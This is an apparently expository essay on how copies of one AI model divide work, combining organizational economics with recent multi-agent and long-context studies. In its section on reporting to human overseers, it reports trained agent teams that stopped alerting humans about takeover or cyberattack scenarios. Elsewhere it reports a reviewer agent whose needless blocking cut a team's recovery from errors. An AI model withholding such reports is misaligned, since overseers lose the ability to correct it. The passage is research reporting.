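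### Sharing the reading

Suppose a manager needs the gist of four reports. Each takes an hour to read, and so does a colleague's summary. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare three ways to organize this kind of work:

| Arrangement | Hours until the manager is done | Total hours of work | A new set of reports every |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager reads all four reports | 4 | 4 | 4 hours |
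| The manager reads two, plus an assistant's summary of the others | 3 | 5 | 3 hours |
| Two assistants read two each, and the manager reads their summaries | 4 | 6 | 2 hours |

The manager gets an answer soonest with one assistant, and the office handles the most reports with two. But three people who each read whole sets alone would finish three sets every four hours, while the manager and two assistants finish two. If reading speed stays constant, the summaries take more time than they save.

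Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) explain in *The Firm as a Communication Network* why firms share the work anyway. People absorb information faster when they specialize in one type, and working together is efficient when this saves more time than communicating takes. In the example, specializing would have to cut the time per document by more than a third, so that six hours of work took less than four.

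A copy doesn't read its hundredth invoice any faster than its first, and all the copies can share the same prompt cache. If all the material fits comfortably into one context, the main reason left to divide the reading among copies is to get an answer sooner. In the example, dividing it takes 25% more work but gives an answer in three hours instead of four.

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the others up to someone who has learned the rarer ones. They ask the next level up because it is hard to find out who knows the answer to an unfamiliar problem.

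Suppose that a hospital billing clerk can learn to answer 80% of questions in 100 hours of training, and the rest in another 900. Training ten clerks to answer everything takes 10,000 hours. Training ten clerks in the common questions and one expert in all of them takes 2,000. If each clerk gets 20 questions a day, together they pass 40 that they can't answer to the expert. Answering these takes the expert four hours at six minutes each. If they take 15 minutes each, the total is ten hours, and the hospital needs a second expert or better-trained clerks. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that the first empirical studies of such hierarchies support many of the theory's main implications.

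Copies don't need to be split into clerks and experts to reduce training, but a similar rule helps decide what to put in their contexts. The operator can put instructions for common questions in every prompt and keep those for rare questions in a file. A copy that gets a rare question can open the file and answer it without having to explain the problem to anyone else.

Becker and Murphy's model implies that cheaper communication makes people more specialized. Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, find that it often does the opposite. In their model, workers can coordinate by sticking to a plan, or they can adapt to local conditions and tell the others. Suppose there are n tasks, each worker does t of them, and a message gets through with probability p. When conditions differ from the plan, a worker should adjust by only a fraction of the difference:

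a / (a + b · (n − t) · (1 − p))

where a is the importance of adapting and b is the importance of fitting in with the other tasks. With ten tasks, one per worker, and a and b both equal to 1, the fraction is 18% if half of the messages get through and 53% if 90% do. Better communication therefore makes it worthwhile to adapt more. But workers who adapt more also benefit more from doing related tasks themselves, so firms may combine jobs. With five tasks per worker, the fraction rises to 67%.

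Copies that share their training lose nothing by combining jobs. A copy that does all ten tasks can adapt fully without sending any messages, so it should take on as many related tasks as it can keep track of.

### What a context window holds and what it costs

A copy's context window limits how much it can keep track of, and the window has to hold everything the copy reads and writes. In the standard design, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

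Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons between tokens in each of the model's layers. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million raises the number of comparisons per layer a hundredfold, from 5 billion to 500 billion, while the rest of the computation grows only tenfold. In the largest version of Llama 3.1, with a context of roughly 100,000 tokens, comparing a new token with the earlier ones takes about as much arithmetic as applying the model's weights. The stored results for a context of that length take up about 50 gigabytes of memory, so the same chips can handle fewer requests at once. Many newer models save compute by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones.

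### Accuracy in long contexts

In most early long-context tests, the model had to find a fact hidden in a long text. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tasks where the answer isn't written anywhere in the text. In one, the model follows balls under cups through a long series of swaps. In two others, it keeps count of piles of coins or keeps a record of open orders in a market. With 512,000 tokens of input, the leading models often did no better on these three tasks than a naive strategy such as guessing.

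Even a small error rate matters in such tasks, because there are many steps. A model that tracks 99.9% of swaps correctly has a 37% chance of tracking a thousand without a mistake. But the researchers told the models not to use code, whereas an agent at work could write a short program to follow the cups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also since released stronger models than the ones tested.

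The models also had trouble learning patterns, for example when predicting a chess player's next move from the player's earlier games. Performance sometimes improved at moderate context lengths but fell in long contexts, even though more games should make the task easier.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 slightly older models with up to a million tokens on the *ATLAS* benchmark, which is unrelated to the language experiments of the same name. They averaged each model's results across text lengths. When they raised the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million, the models' overall scores fell by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while that of a version of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5%. Part of the loss comes from short context windows, because the researchers cut out the middle of a text when it was too long for a model.

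The losses also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding the right passage among several similar ones fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 on learning from examples in its context. Many models lost less on code than on finding information.

How well a model performs can also depend on where the evidence appears in its context. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a model that chooses from fixed options all did worst when the key sentence was near the middle of the context. Researchers had found the same pattern in earlier language models.

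A long context may do less harm than text that competes with the evidence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 trials with five small open models (0.5 to 3 billion weights). When the added text was neutral, four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. A single statement with a conflicting answer multiplied the loss of accuracy by 9 to 110. The share of attention that the evidence received explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2 to 8%.

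If larger models behave similarly, dividing contexts by profession may not improve accuracy much. A surgical guideline would have little effect on a copy that is checking an invoice. Last year's billing rules would be more likely to cause errors, because they look like this year's but give different answers. An operator would gain more by removing outdated rules than by separating surgical material from accounting material.

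### Splitting material among fresh contexts

When there is too much material for one context, an orchestrator can divide it among copies. Suppose a hospital wants to check a million tokens of records for dangerous treatments:

1. The orchestrator looks at a list of the records and divides them into ten parts of 100,000 tokens.
2. It starts ten copies and gives each one a part, the question and a description of what to report.
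3. Each copy reads its part in a fresh context and writes a summary of 1,000 tokens.
4. The orchestrator reads the summaries, which take up 10,000 tokens, and asks for more detail where it needs to.
5. It combines the findings into an answer.

In the standard design, the ten copies make about 50 billion comparisons per layer in total, a tenth as many as one copy would need for the same text. They can also work at the same time, and none of them needs special skills. Developers can train models for this kind of teamwork, but the basic method works without that training.

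The summaries leave out 99% of the text, and each copy has to decide what to keep without seeing the other parts. For example, one part may mention an allergy and another may mention a drug that triggers it. If the two facts are in random places, the same copy reads both only 10% of the time. Otherwise, both summaries have to include a detail that looks unimportant on its own. If each does so 20% of the time, the orchestrator gets both facts in only 4% of these cases. Overall, the team can spot the danger about 14% of the time.

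Research on organizations suggests how to reduce this problem. Jacques Crémer, whose work Garicano and Prat describe, showed that a firm should group its units so that what passes between divisions is as predictable as possible. Here, the orchestrator should keep all of a patient's records in the same part. Garicano and Prat also describe a result that the best shared vocabulary for workers to report problems has precise words for common events and vague words for rare ones. This saves effort on average, but a copy that summarizes this way will be least precise about the unusual cases that a safety check is meant to find.

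Some summaries keep everything that matters. In the cup game, any series of consecutive swaps is equivalent to a single rearrangement of the cups. So ten copies can each work out the rearrangement for a tenth of the swaps without knowing where the balls started, and the orchestrator can combine the results exactly. Market orders are harder to divide this way because what happens to a new order depends on which earlier orders are still open.

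A longer context window lets one copy read both the allergy and the prescription. That copy would do better than the team in the example if it noticed the connection more than 14% of the time. Longer windows reduce the need to split up material, as long as models stay accurate when using them and the extra compute isn't too expensive.

External memory, such as a searchable set of files, lets a copy load only the material it needs into its context. But the copy has to know what to search for, and it won't look up an allergy it has no reason to suspect. External memory is more reliable for tracking changes. A copy following the coin piles can write down the new totals after each batch of moves and clear the old moves from its context, so its notes stay short however long the game lasts.

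### A generalist among narrower agents

The market of agents in *Economy of Minds* seems to show that narrow assignments are useful even when everything fits in the context window. All the agents ran on the same frozen model and differed only in their instructions and tools. At each step, the agents that considered themselves relevant bid in an auction. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and the last agent to act collected the reward for a correct result. Agents also paid rent, and the program removed those that went bankrupt and made altered versions of successful ones.

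In the financial research version, each specialist had one of four tools, and the researchers then added a generalist with all four. It briefly multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth of 30 training tasks, but soon only one was left. Two families of specialists, one for company filings and one for web searches, each grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers explain that the generalist had to spread its "prompt budget" over too many responsibilities.

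This can't mean that the generalist ran out of space, because its final instructions were fewer than 150 words. They may still have been too vague, but they included many of the same points as the specialists' instructions. The generalist had to trace numbers back to their sources, compare sources and prefer company totals to regional figures. The web search agents also learned to trace numbers and compare sources, and the filings agents learned to tell totals from partial figures.

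The design of the market may also explain the result. A new agent bid slightly more than its highest-bidding competitor in its first auction, and its bid never changed after that. The size of a family therefore depended partly on which agents were rich when the program made new ones. The market also sold control one step at a time, so the generalist gained little from being able to do a whole task by itself.

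The test scores don't show a clear advantage for narrow agents either. Before training, the specialists together scored 45%, the same as a single agent with all the tools. After training, they scored 60%, compared with 50% for a method in which agents with all the tools also improved themselves. The test had only 20 questions, so the two trained systems differed by two questions.

In the scientific research version, instructions that covered more work seem to have helped. The agent that carried out derivations started with four general instructions and ended with eight that were more specific, including checks that a separate verifier had often done before. Some later tasks took three steps, compared with ten for an earlier successful one. This is weak evidence because the tasks were different, but it suggests that an agent can take on more responsibilities without getting worse.

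A better test would give the generalist the specialists' final instructions word for word and let it complete whole tasks. If it still did worse than the specialists, the explanation that its instructions are spread across too many tasks would be much more convincing. The researchers didn't run this test or vary the breadth of the instructions while keeping the tools the same.

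## What happens when copies of one model divide a task

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's treatment, and the hospital wants ten copies of a model to write the appeal. Each copy could write the whole appeal, and the hospital could send the best one. Or each copy could write a different section. The hospital could also give the copies different roles, so that one plans the appeal, some draft it and others look for mistakes. Having every copy write the whole appeal gives the hospital more attempts to choose from, while dividing up the sections mainly saves time. Only the copies with different roles are specialized, and their specialization comes from the context each one is given.

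Experiments on teams of AI agents often change several of these things at once, and also let the team use more compute than a single agent. If the team does better, its roles may not have contributed to the improvement.

### Bottlenecks and parallel work

In a fast-food kitchen, each cook can make whole meals, while a fine restaurant may have one cook for sauces and another for roasts. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that the better arrangement depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. With enough space and equipment, two cooks can each make whole meals without getting in each other's way. If they would have to wait for the same stove, it is better for them to take on different steps.

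Their measure adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a job gets with more processors when part of it can't be split up. Let f_i be the share of the total time that step i takes, and B_i the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the step by a factor of

s_i = min(N, B_i) / min(N − 1, B_i)

and the speed-up for the whole task, which they call its parallelizability, is

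S = 1 / Σ(f_i / s_i)

Suppose soup spends half its preparation time in the pot, and fetching ingredients and serving take the other half. With two pots, a second cook doubles the speed of every step, so the speedup S is 2. With one pot, the second cook speeds up only the fetching and serving, so S is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33. It may then be better for one cook to fill the pot while the other gets the bowls and serves. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it measures what a second generalist adds, not what two specialists would achieve.

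Mieczkowski and colleagues tested it in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents make soup together. They trained pairs of agents from scratch in 3,200 different kitchens and scored each pair's specialization from 0 (both agents did the same mix of actions) to 1 (they had no actions in common). Pairs specialized less where parallelizability was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. Extra pots made pairs specialize less, while narrow passages and longer recipes made them specialize more. In a second experiment, where all the kitchens were the same size, the correlation was −0.67.

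Agents also specialized more in larger kitchens, even where generalists should have been faster. In *A Normative Account of Specialization* (2025), Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest that specializing makes the task easier to learn. These agents had to learn by trial and error, and a narrow role leaves less to learn. Copies of a trained general model already have the skills, so this reason should matter much less for them. But the bottlenecks remain, even for copies that share weights. If two copies rewrite the same page of an appeal at once, somebody has to resolve the conflict between their versions.

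### A team of copies against a single agent

The most detailed evidence on teams of copies comes from Avalon-M1, which Zarov and colleagues trained to work as a company of one CEO agent and up to eight specialists. The agents shared one reward. After each task, the researchers compared the team's total score with those of other attempts at the same task, then reinforced or discouraged everything the agents had written by the same amount, without trying to work out which agent deserved the credit. A time limit, which rose from two hours to about five during training, made parallel work worthwhile if it got more done before the deadline.

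Zarov and colleagues then compared the team with a single agent working normally and with one that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. They also compared it with eight agents that attempted the task separately, after which another copy picked the best answer.

| Test | One agent | Team with up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts |
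|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
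| Difficult software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

The team beat the normal single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. But most of the gain came from using more compute. Where the team led, a single agent given as many tokens closed about four fifths of the gap. The team's average lead over eight separate attempts was less than a point.

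Organizing the work helped most on JobBench, where the team beat both alternatives. Eight separate attempts were better for finding obscure facts, probably because only one of them has to find the answer and the copy that chooses between them can often recognize it.

Other comparisons at equal budgets favor the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested models from three families on questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team, including teams that debated, took different roles or split up the question, unless the single agent became bad enough at using its context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and, according to Zarov and colleagues' summary, found that coordination helps less as the single agent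 gets stronger.

Avalon's teams did save time, though. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each task would take without delays from busy servers. The team needed about a third as long as a single agent that wrote as many tokens, for example 48 minutes per olympiad problem instead of 132. It also needed less than 60% of the time that eight separate attempts took, since those had to wait for the slowest agent and then for a copy to read all eight. A single agent writes all its tokens one after another, while in the team the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order usually contained only a quarter to a half of the tokens.

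Hiring and planning also take time. On health conversations, which took under three minutes, the team was three times slower than the normal single agent. When Zarov and colleagues limited research time on the DRACO reports, the team did worse with three minutes but better with five, ten or twenty.

Teams didn't help with coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, one agent solved 14 of the 51 tasks, a team with up to two hires solved 18, and a team with up to eight solved 12. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but the large team also did worse on Terminal-Bench and gained almost nothing on a third coding benchmark. Zarov and colleagues cite a project at Anthropic where sixteen agents got in one another's way while working on the same bug. They also cite OpenAI's advice against using several agents when they often have to change the same material. A shared program may be a bottleneck, like the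 single pot in the kitchen.

### The roles that Avalon's agents chose

During training, Avalon's CEO changed which roles it hired for and how it divided the work. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a title such as "Lead Engineer" rose from about 1% to 11%. Across all tasks, the share with a checking role, such as verifier or critic, doubled from 13% to 26%. At first, 71% of the plans for building software gave each agent a different component. By the end, 36% did, while 49% had one main builder and others who tested and reviewed the work.

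The lead mostly built rather than managed. It used tools for production work twice as often as the other specialists and made 6.5% of its tool calls to coordinate, compared with 31% for the others. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's writing on software, where one person does the central work and the others assist. This division of work also fits Mieczkowski and colleagues' account, because copies that can't all edit a program at once can still test it. The lead had the same weights as the other copies, so greater skill can't explain why it got the job.

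The roles may have come partly from the experiment's design. Zarov and colleagues put a CEO in charge from the start and penalized teams during training for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed. The original model had also learned from human writing, which describes companies with lead engineers. Several habits changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the roles improved the results.

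### Removing the roles

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, compared a standard team of three agents with assigned roles to a role-free team. In the standard team, a planner broke a mathematics problem into steps, an executor worked out an answer and a reviewer decided whether to submit it. In the role-free team, all three agents got the same prompt to continue the work and give their current best answer. Both teams ran on the same model and had six rounds per problem. After each wrong submission, an evaluator that knew the solution gave the team a hint.

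The roles made the agents specialize. With roles, all three agents gave their own answer in at most 12% of first rounds, compared with about 85% or more without roles. But this specialization didn't improve the first answer the team submitted. For two of the three models, accuracy was about the same with and without roles, and for the third it was five points higher without them.

The teams differed more in how often they recovered from a wrong first answer. With Gemma 4, the team with roles later solved 22% of the problems it had first got wrong, compared with 61% for the role-free team. The reviewer on the team with roles often refused to submit anything, so that team made only 1.3 submissions per failed problem instead of 3.2 and got fewer hints. Yang and colleagues then kept the roles but submitted the team's answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a sample of 400 problems,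 this raised the recovery rate from 20% to 61%.

That last test used one model and ran only once, but it suggests that the reviewer's power to block submissions, rather than the division of work, caused the damage. Wrong submissions also carried no penalty in this experiment. A hospital using such a system to write prescriptions would want a stricter reviewer.

Job titles alone seem to change a model's results very little. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, five data analysis tasks. In some prompts they called it a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, and in others they gave it no title. The results were nearly identical.

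Instructions on how an expert would do the work helped much more, greatly improving the results on three of the five tasks even without a title. On one of these, the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it sorts items into categories, rose from 65 to 95 out of 100. On another task, predicting Yelp star ratings, most versions with expert instructions scored a perfect 100. This is suspicious, since a program can get such a score by using data that reveals the answer, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. But any copy can follow written instructions, and a hospital that has good ones can give them to every copy that needs them.

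### What coordination costs

Zarov and colleagues use two simple formulas for the time that teams spend coordinating. Suppose a link between two agents takes up a share c of each one's time. If all n agents have links to one another, each has n − 1 links and spends this share of its time on them:

c(n − 1)

A reporting tree needs only n − 1 links for the whole team. Each link takes up time at both ends, so the average share is

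2c(n − 1)/n

For a CEO and eight specialists, n is 9. Full connection takes 8c of each member's time, and a tree takes about 1.8c on average. If c is 5%, full connection takes 40% and a tree about 9%. A manager can be overloaded even when the average is low. If all eight specialists report directly to the CEO, the CEO still spends 40% of its time on them.

In Avalon's long tasks, the share of working time that agents spent on coordination rose from 12% when the CEO could hire one specialist to 27% with four and 30% with eight. Teams didn't always hire as many as they could, so Zarov and colleagues fitted the formulas to the actual team sizes:

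| Agents, including the CEO | Measured share | Tree, with c = 16.2% | Full connection, with c = 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

The tree fits much better, though partly because Zarov and colleagues counted all use of the shared archive as coordination. The agents also didn't communicate strictly through a tree. Specialists spent at most about 3% of their time dealing with the CEO, but up to 12% dealing with one another in the larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which varied the number of agents but kept their role prompts the same, also suggests that a structured team can limit coordination overhead.

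Coordination prevents duplicated work and catches errors, so some of the time spent on it is worthwhile. Teams that could hire five to eight specialists scored best when they spent 15 to 20% of their time coordinating, and below average when they spent almost none. But unlike people in Becker and Murphy's model, the copies don't become more skilled by dividing the work, so gains in speed or accuracy have to justify the time.

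Zarov and colleagues also combine coordination with Amdahl's law. Relative to a single agent, a team takes

(1 − p) + p/(n · φ · ρ) + d

where p is the share of the work that agents can divide, φ is the share of their time they spend on the task itself, ρ is the share of their parallel work that is useful, and d is the extra delay from waiting for one another. Take nine agents that spend 30% of their time coordinating, so φ is 0.7. If p is 0.9, ρ is 0.8 and d is 0.05, they finish in about a third of the time. Nine agents working for a third of the time add up to three times as much work as one agent would have needed. If they can divide only half of the work, they take 65% of the time and the total is nearly six times as much.

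Avalon's output grew more slowly than its team size. Lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. In tasks that allowed many different approaches, the exponent was 0.66, so eight specialists wrote about four times as much as one. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though, and a task with a fixed specification may not need more of them.

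### Very large teams

As a team grows, it soon becomes impossible for every member to coordinate with every other. With c at 4.8%, 22 agents would spend all their time coordinating. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents, or around 50 million possible pairs, but they sent only 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one recipient, about 95% of the pairs never exchanged one. The agents wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens per message, so they mostly worked on their own.

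People also did some of the coordinating. OpenAI let agents communicate only within their own group, and its researchers passed key ideas between groups. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Zarov and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent. The proof therefore shows that a huge team of copies can solve a very hard problem in days, but not how much dividing the work contributed.

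Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. Zarov and colleagues report that scores rose with team size, but by less and less. When a hundred copies had only messaging tools and had to write proofs that a computer could check, about a dozen of them became leaders of smaller groups. On a different task, building a knowledge base, copies of the same model formed no such hierarchy. Copies can thus take on different roles without anyone assigning them, if the task calls for it.

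The best way to connect a large team also depends on the task. Orogat and colleagues tested networks of up to 100 agents. Only teams in which every agent could message every other agent reached consensus reliably. But when 50 agents had to pair off, a fully connected team had a success rate of 24%, compared with 80% for a hierarchy. The test gave the fully connected team 3 rounds of messages and the hierarchy 13, which may explain part of the gap.

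### Reporting to human overseers

During training, the share of Avalon's teams in which at least one agent checked another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But the agents didn't become more willing to tell people outside the team about a problem. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenarios, with 30 runs of each at ten points during training.

| Scenario | Who reported, and to whom | Early in training (step 50) | End of training (step 200) |
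|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to the committee or an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% |
| Engineers have to sign a falsified safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 53% |

In the safety report scenario, the share fell below 40%, recovered to 68% and then slipped again, so there was no clear change overall. In the other two scenarios, reporting collapsed and never recovered.

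The agents almost always refused to take the harmful action themselves. None took control from the committee or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. The agents also usually recognized that something was wrong. Near the end of training, however, fewer agents in the cyberattack scenario considered alerting anyone. At step 200, at least one agent considered it in only 70% of runs, down from nearly all runs earlier.

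Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting to outsiders declined because the training rewarded only progress on the task, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't put a single agent through the same training, so the decline may have little to do with working in a team. They plan to reward this reporting in future training, which would show whether the same kind of team can learn to keep people informed.

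## What each copy learns on the job

The agents in an Avalon team started from the same weights and worked together for a few hours. A copy that handled one hospital's bills for a year would learn many more things that other copies don't know. It might find out that a certain insurer rejects any claim without a second signature, or that the pharmacy's stock list is always a day old. People learn these things too, which is one reason an employer can't easily replace an experienced worker with an equally qualified newcomer. If copies can't pass this knowledge on, they will become specialists just by working in different places.

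### Skills that are worth little elsewhere

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguished two kinds of on-the-job training, though most training is a mixture of both. General training is as useful at other firms as at the one that provides it, so a doctor who trains at one hospital can work at another. Specific training is more useful at the firm that provides it. Becker counted getting to know an organization as specific training, since knowing who approves what in one hospital is little help in the next.

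The mixture affects who pays. After general training, other employers will pay the worker more, so the firm can't recover its costs and makes the trainee bear them through a lower wage. Specific training doesn't raise what other employers will pay. But if the firm paid for all of it, it would lose the investment when the worker quit, and if the worker paid, a layoff would have the same effect. Becker concluded that they share both the cost and the return. The wage during training is then

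W = M − (1 − a) · C

where M is what the worker could produce without stopping to train, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the firm's share. Suppose M is $60,000 and C is $20,000. If the training is completely general, a is 0 and the trainee earns $40,000. If it is specific and the hospital bears three quarters of the cost, the trainee earns $55,000.

After training workers in skills specific to the firm, the firm pays them more than they could earn elsewhere because it doesn't want to lose them. Becker quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, even though he probably couldn't get half that salary anywhere else.

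A hospital whose head clerk is an AI copy is better off if the copy's knowledge is in files, because the hospital can use them to start a second copy or replace the first.

### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) used the importance of local knowledge to argue against central planning. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Knowing that a machine is standing idle can be as useful as knowing a better technique.

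A central planner has trouble using such knowledge, partly because it arrives as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who needs only a little information from elsewhere and can get much of it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

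AI makes it easier to collect local knowledge. A copy can send its complete record to a central developer, while clerks can report only what they remember and have time to explain. The developer can train on a million such records without first reducing them to totals. But training is too slow for some local knowledge. If an operating room becomes free this afternoon, the hospital has to use that information today. Training a new model on it would take too long, and no other hospital would benefit.

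### Where a copy keeps what it learns

Suppose two copies of one model do the billing at two hospitals, and each learns nine local facts a day. After 200 days, each knows 1,800 facts the other doesn't. They are no longer interchangeable, because swapping them would set both hospitals back.

But if the facts are in a file and take up 50 tokens each, the whole file is only 90,000 tokens long. At the normal price of Claude Fable 5.2, a new copy can read it for 72 cents. The two copies are then interchangeable again, as long as they wrote down everything that mattered. How easily copies can share their knowledge depends on where they keep it:

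| Where the knowledge is | Giving it to another copy | Combining it with another copy's knowledge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and stored files | Copy the files, which also works with a different model | Put the files together and sort out contradictions | A copy has to write the knowledge down and find it again |
| A long context | Start another copy from the same context | Join the texts and process them again | The size of the context window |
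| Changed weights | Copy the weights, or only the changes if the base model is the same | Train one model on both sets of experience, or merge the changes | Forgetting and interference |

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks notes will never be enough for whole jobs. In the podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next. However long the line gets, no student will play well on the first try, because the player's own brain has to absorb the experience.

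The comparison is fair for skills that take practice, but a copy of a general model isn't a beginner. It already knows accounting, and a note about the second signature is enough. Notes are less useful for judgments that the copy can't fully explain, such as which of a doctor's vague comments needs a phone call. Continual learning could help with those by changing the weights.

### Pooled experience

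In a 2019 report, Drexler argues that it is inefficient for AI systems to learn as individuals. If N systems do similar work and send their experience to one developer, they gather experience N times as fast as one system would, and the training cost per system is 1/N as large. Drexler points out that people can't pool experience this way, partly because learning from others takes time away from gaining experience of their own.

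His example is self-driving cars. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 15,000 kilometers a year, and a certain hazard comes up once every 10 million kilometers. One car would meet it about once in 670 years, but the fleet would meet it 150 times a year. The developer can use these cases to improve every car.

Pooling also saves human attention. A system that needs advice the first time it meets each of a thousand common situations may be too much work to supervise on its own. If a thousand systems share the answers, each has to ask only once on average. And if the developer corrects every new kind of error before it happens again, the chance that any particular one of N systems makes that error is at most 1/N.

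Drexler limits the argument to systems that have similar tasks. Even copies with the same job title may have only part of their work in common. Suppose a thousand copies work in a thousand hospitals and each learns ten things a day. Nine are useful only in its own hospital, and one, such as a faster way to find errors in a claim, would help all the other copies. Together they learn 10,000 things a day, 1,000 of them useful to every copy.

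| | Copies share nothing | Copies share everything | Copies share only what is of general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items each copy has to keep per day | 10 | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| Items useful to that copy | 10 | 1,009 | 1,009 |
| Tokens per day, at 50 per item | 500 | 500,000 | about 50,000 |

If the copies shared everything they learned, they would fill a context window of a million tokens in two days, mostly with facts about other hospitals. If they shared only the general lessons, they would fill it in about 20 days. The nine local facts a copy learns each day take up only 450 tokens, so they would take six years to fill the same window. It therefore makes sense to train the general lessons into weights that all the copies use, and to keep the local facts in each hospital's own files.

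Somebody has to sort the items, though. If the copies wrongly marked 5% of their local facts as general, they would add 450 useless items to the shared pool every day, or almost a third of the total. Some of these might also be confidential.

The example assumes that the copies never discover the same thing twice. Suppose instead that there are only 1,000 general lessons, and each copy comes across one at random every day. The copies would find about 630 new lessons on the first day, 230 on the second and 85 on the third. Patel expects a similar decline in a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see much that the others had missed. Local facts don't run out this way, because staff, suppliers and rules keep changing, so the copies would come to differ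 mainly in what they know about their own workplaces.

### Forgetting

Even the general lessons are hard to add to a model that is already in use. Training on new material can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a significant barrier to continual learning, which it describes as one of the major unresolved problems in machine learning.

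*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrated the problem in AI systems that learned four kinds of parking in sequence, with 500,000 training steps on each. Under two of the three training methods, the systems got worse at the earlier kinds after training on later ones. Systems trained with the third method kept their old skills as long as the stored experience they trained on still included enough examples of them. Systems that started with parallel parking also did worse at the other kinds than systems that started with perpendicular parking.

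A hospital could avoid some forgetting in the same way, by mixing old cases into each round of training. But it would have to keep those cases, including patient records it might prefer to delete.

Several studies had suggested that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, causes much less forgetting than training it to imitate examples. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested both methods on models that work with images and text, and found that both caused catastrophic forgetting. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, a common safeguard, did not reduce forgetting in these experiments and made the model worse at learning new tasks.

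Some AI researchers expected faster progress. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The experiments from the second half of the year don't support this optimism, but they used small models, and the leading companies may know more than they publish.

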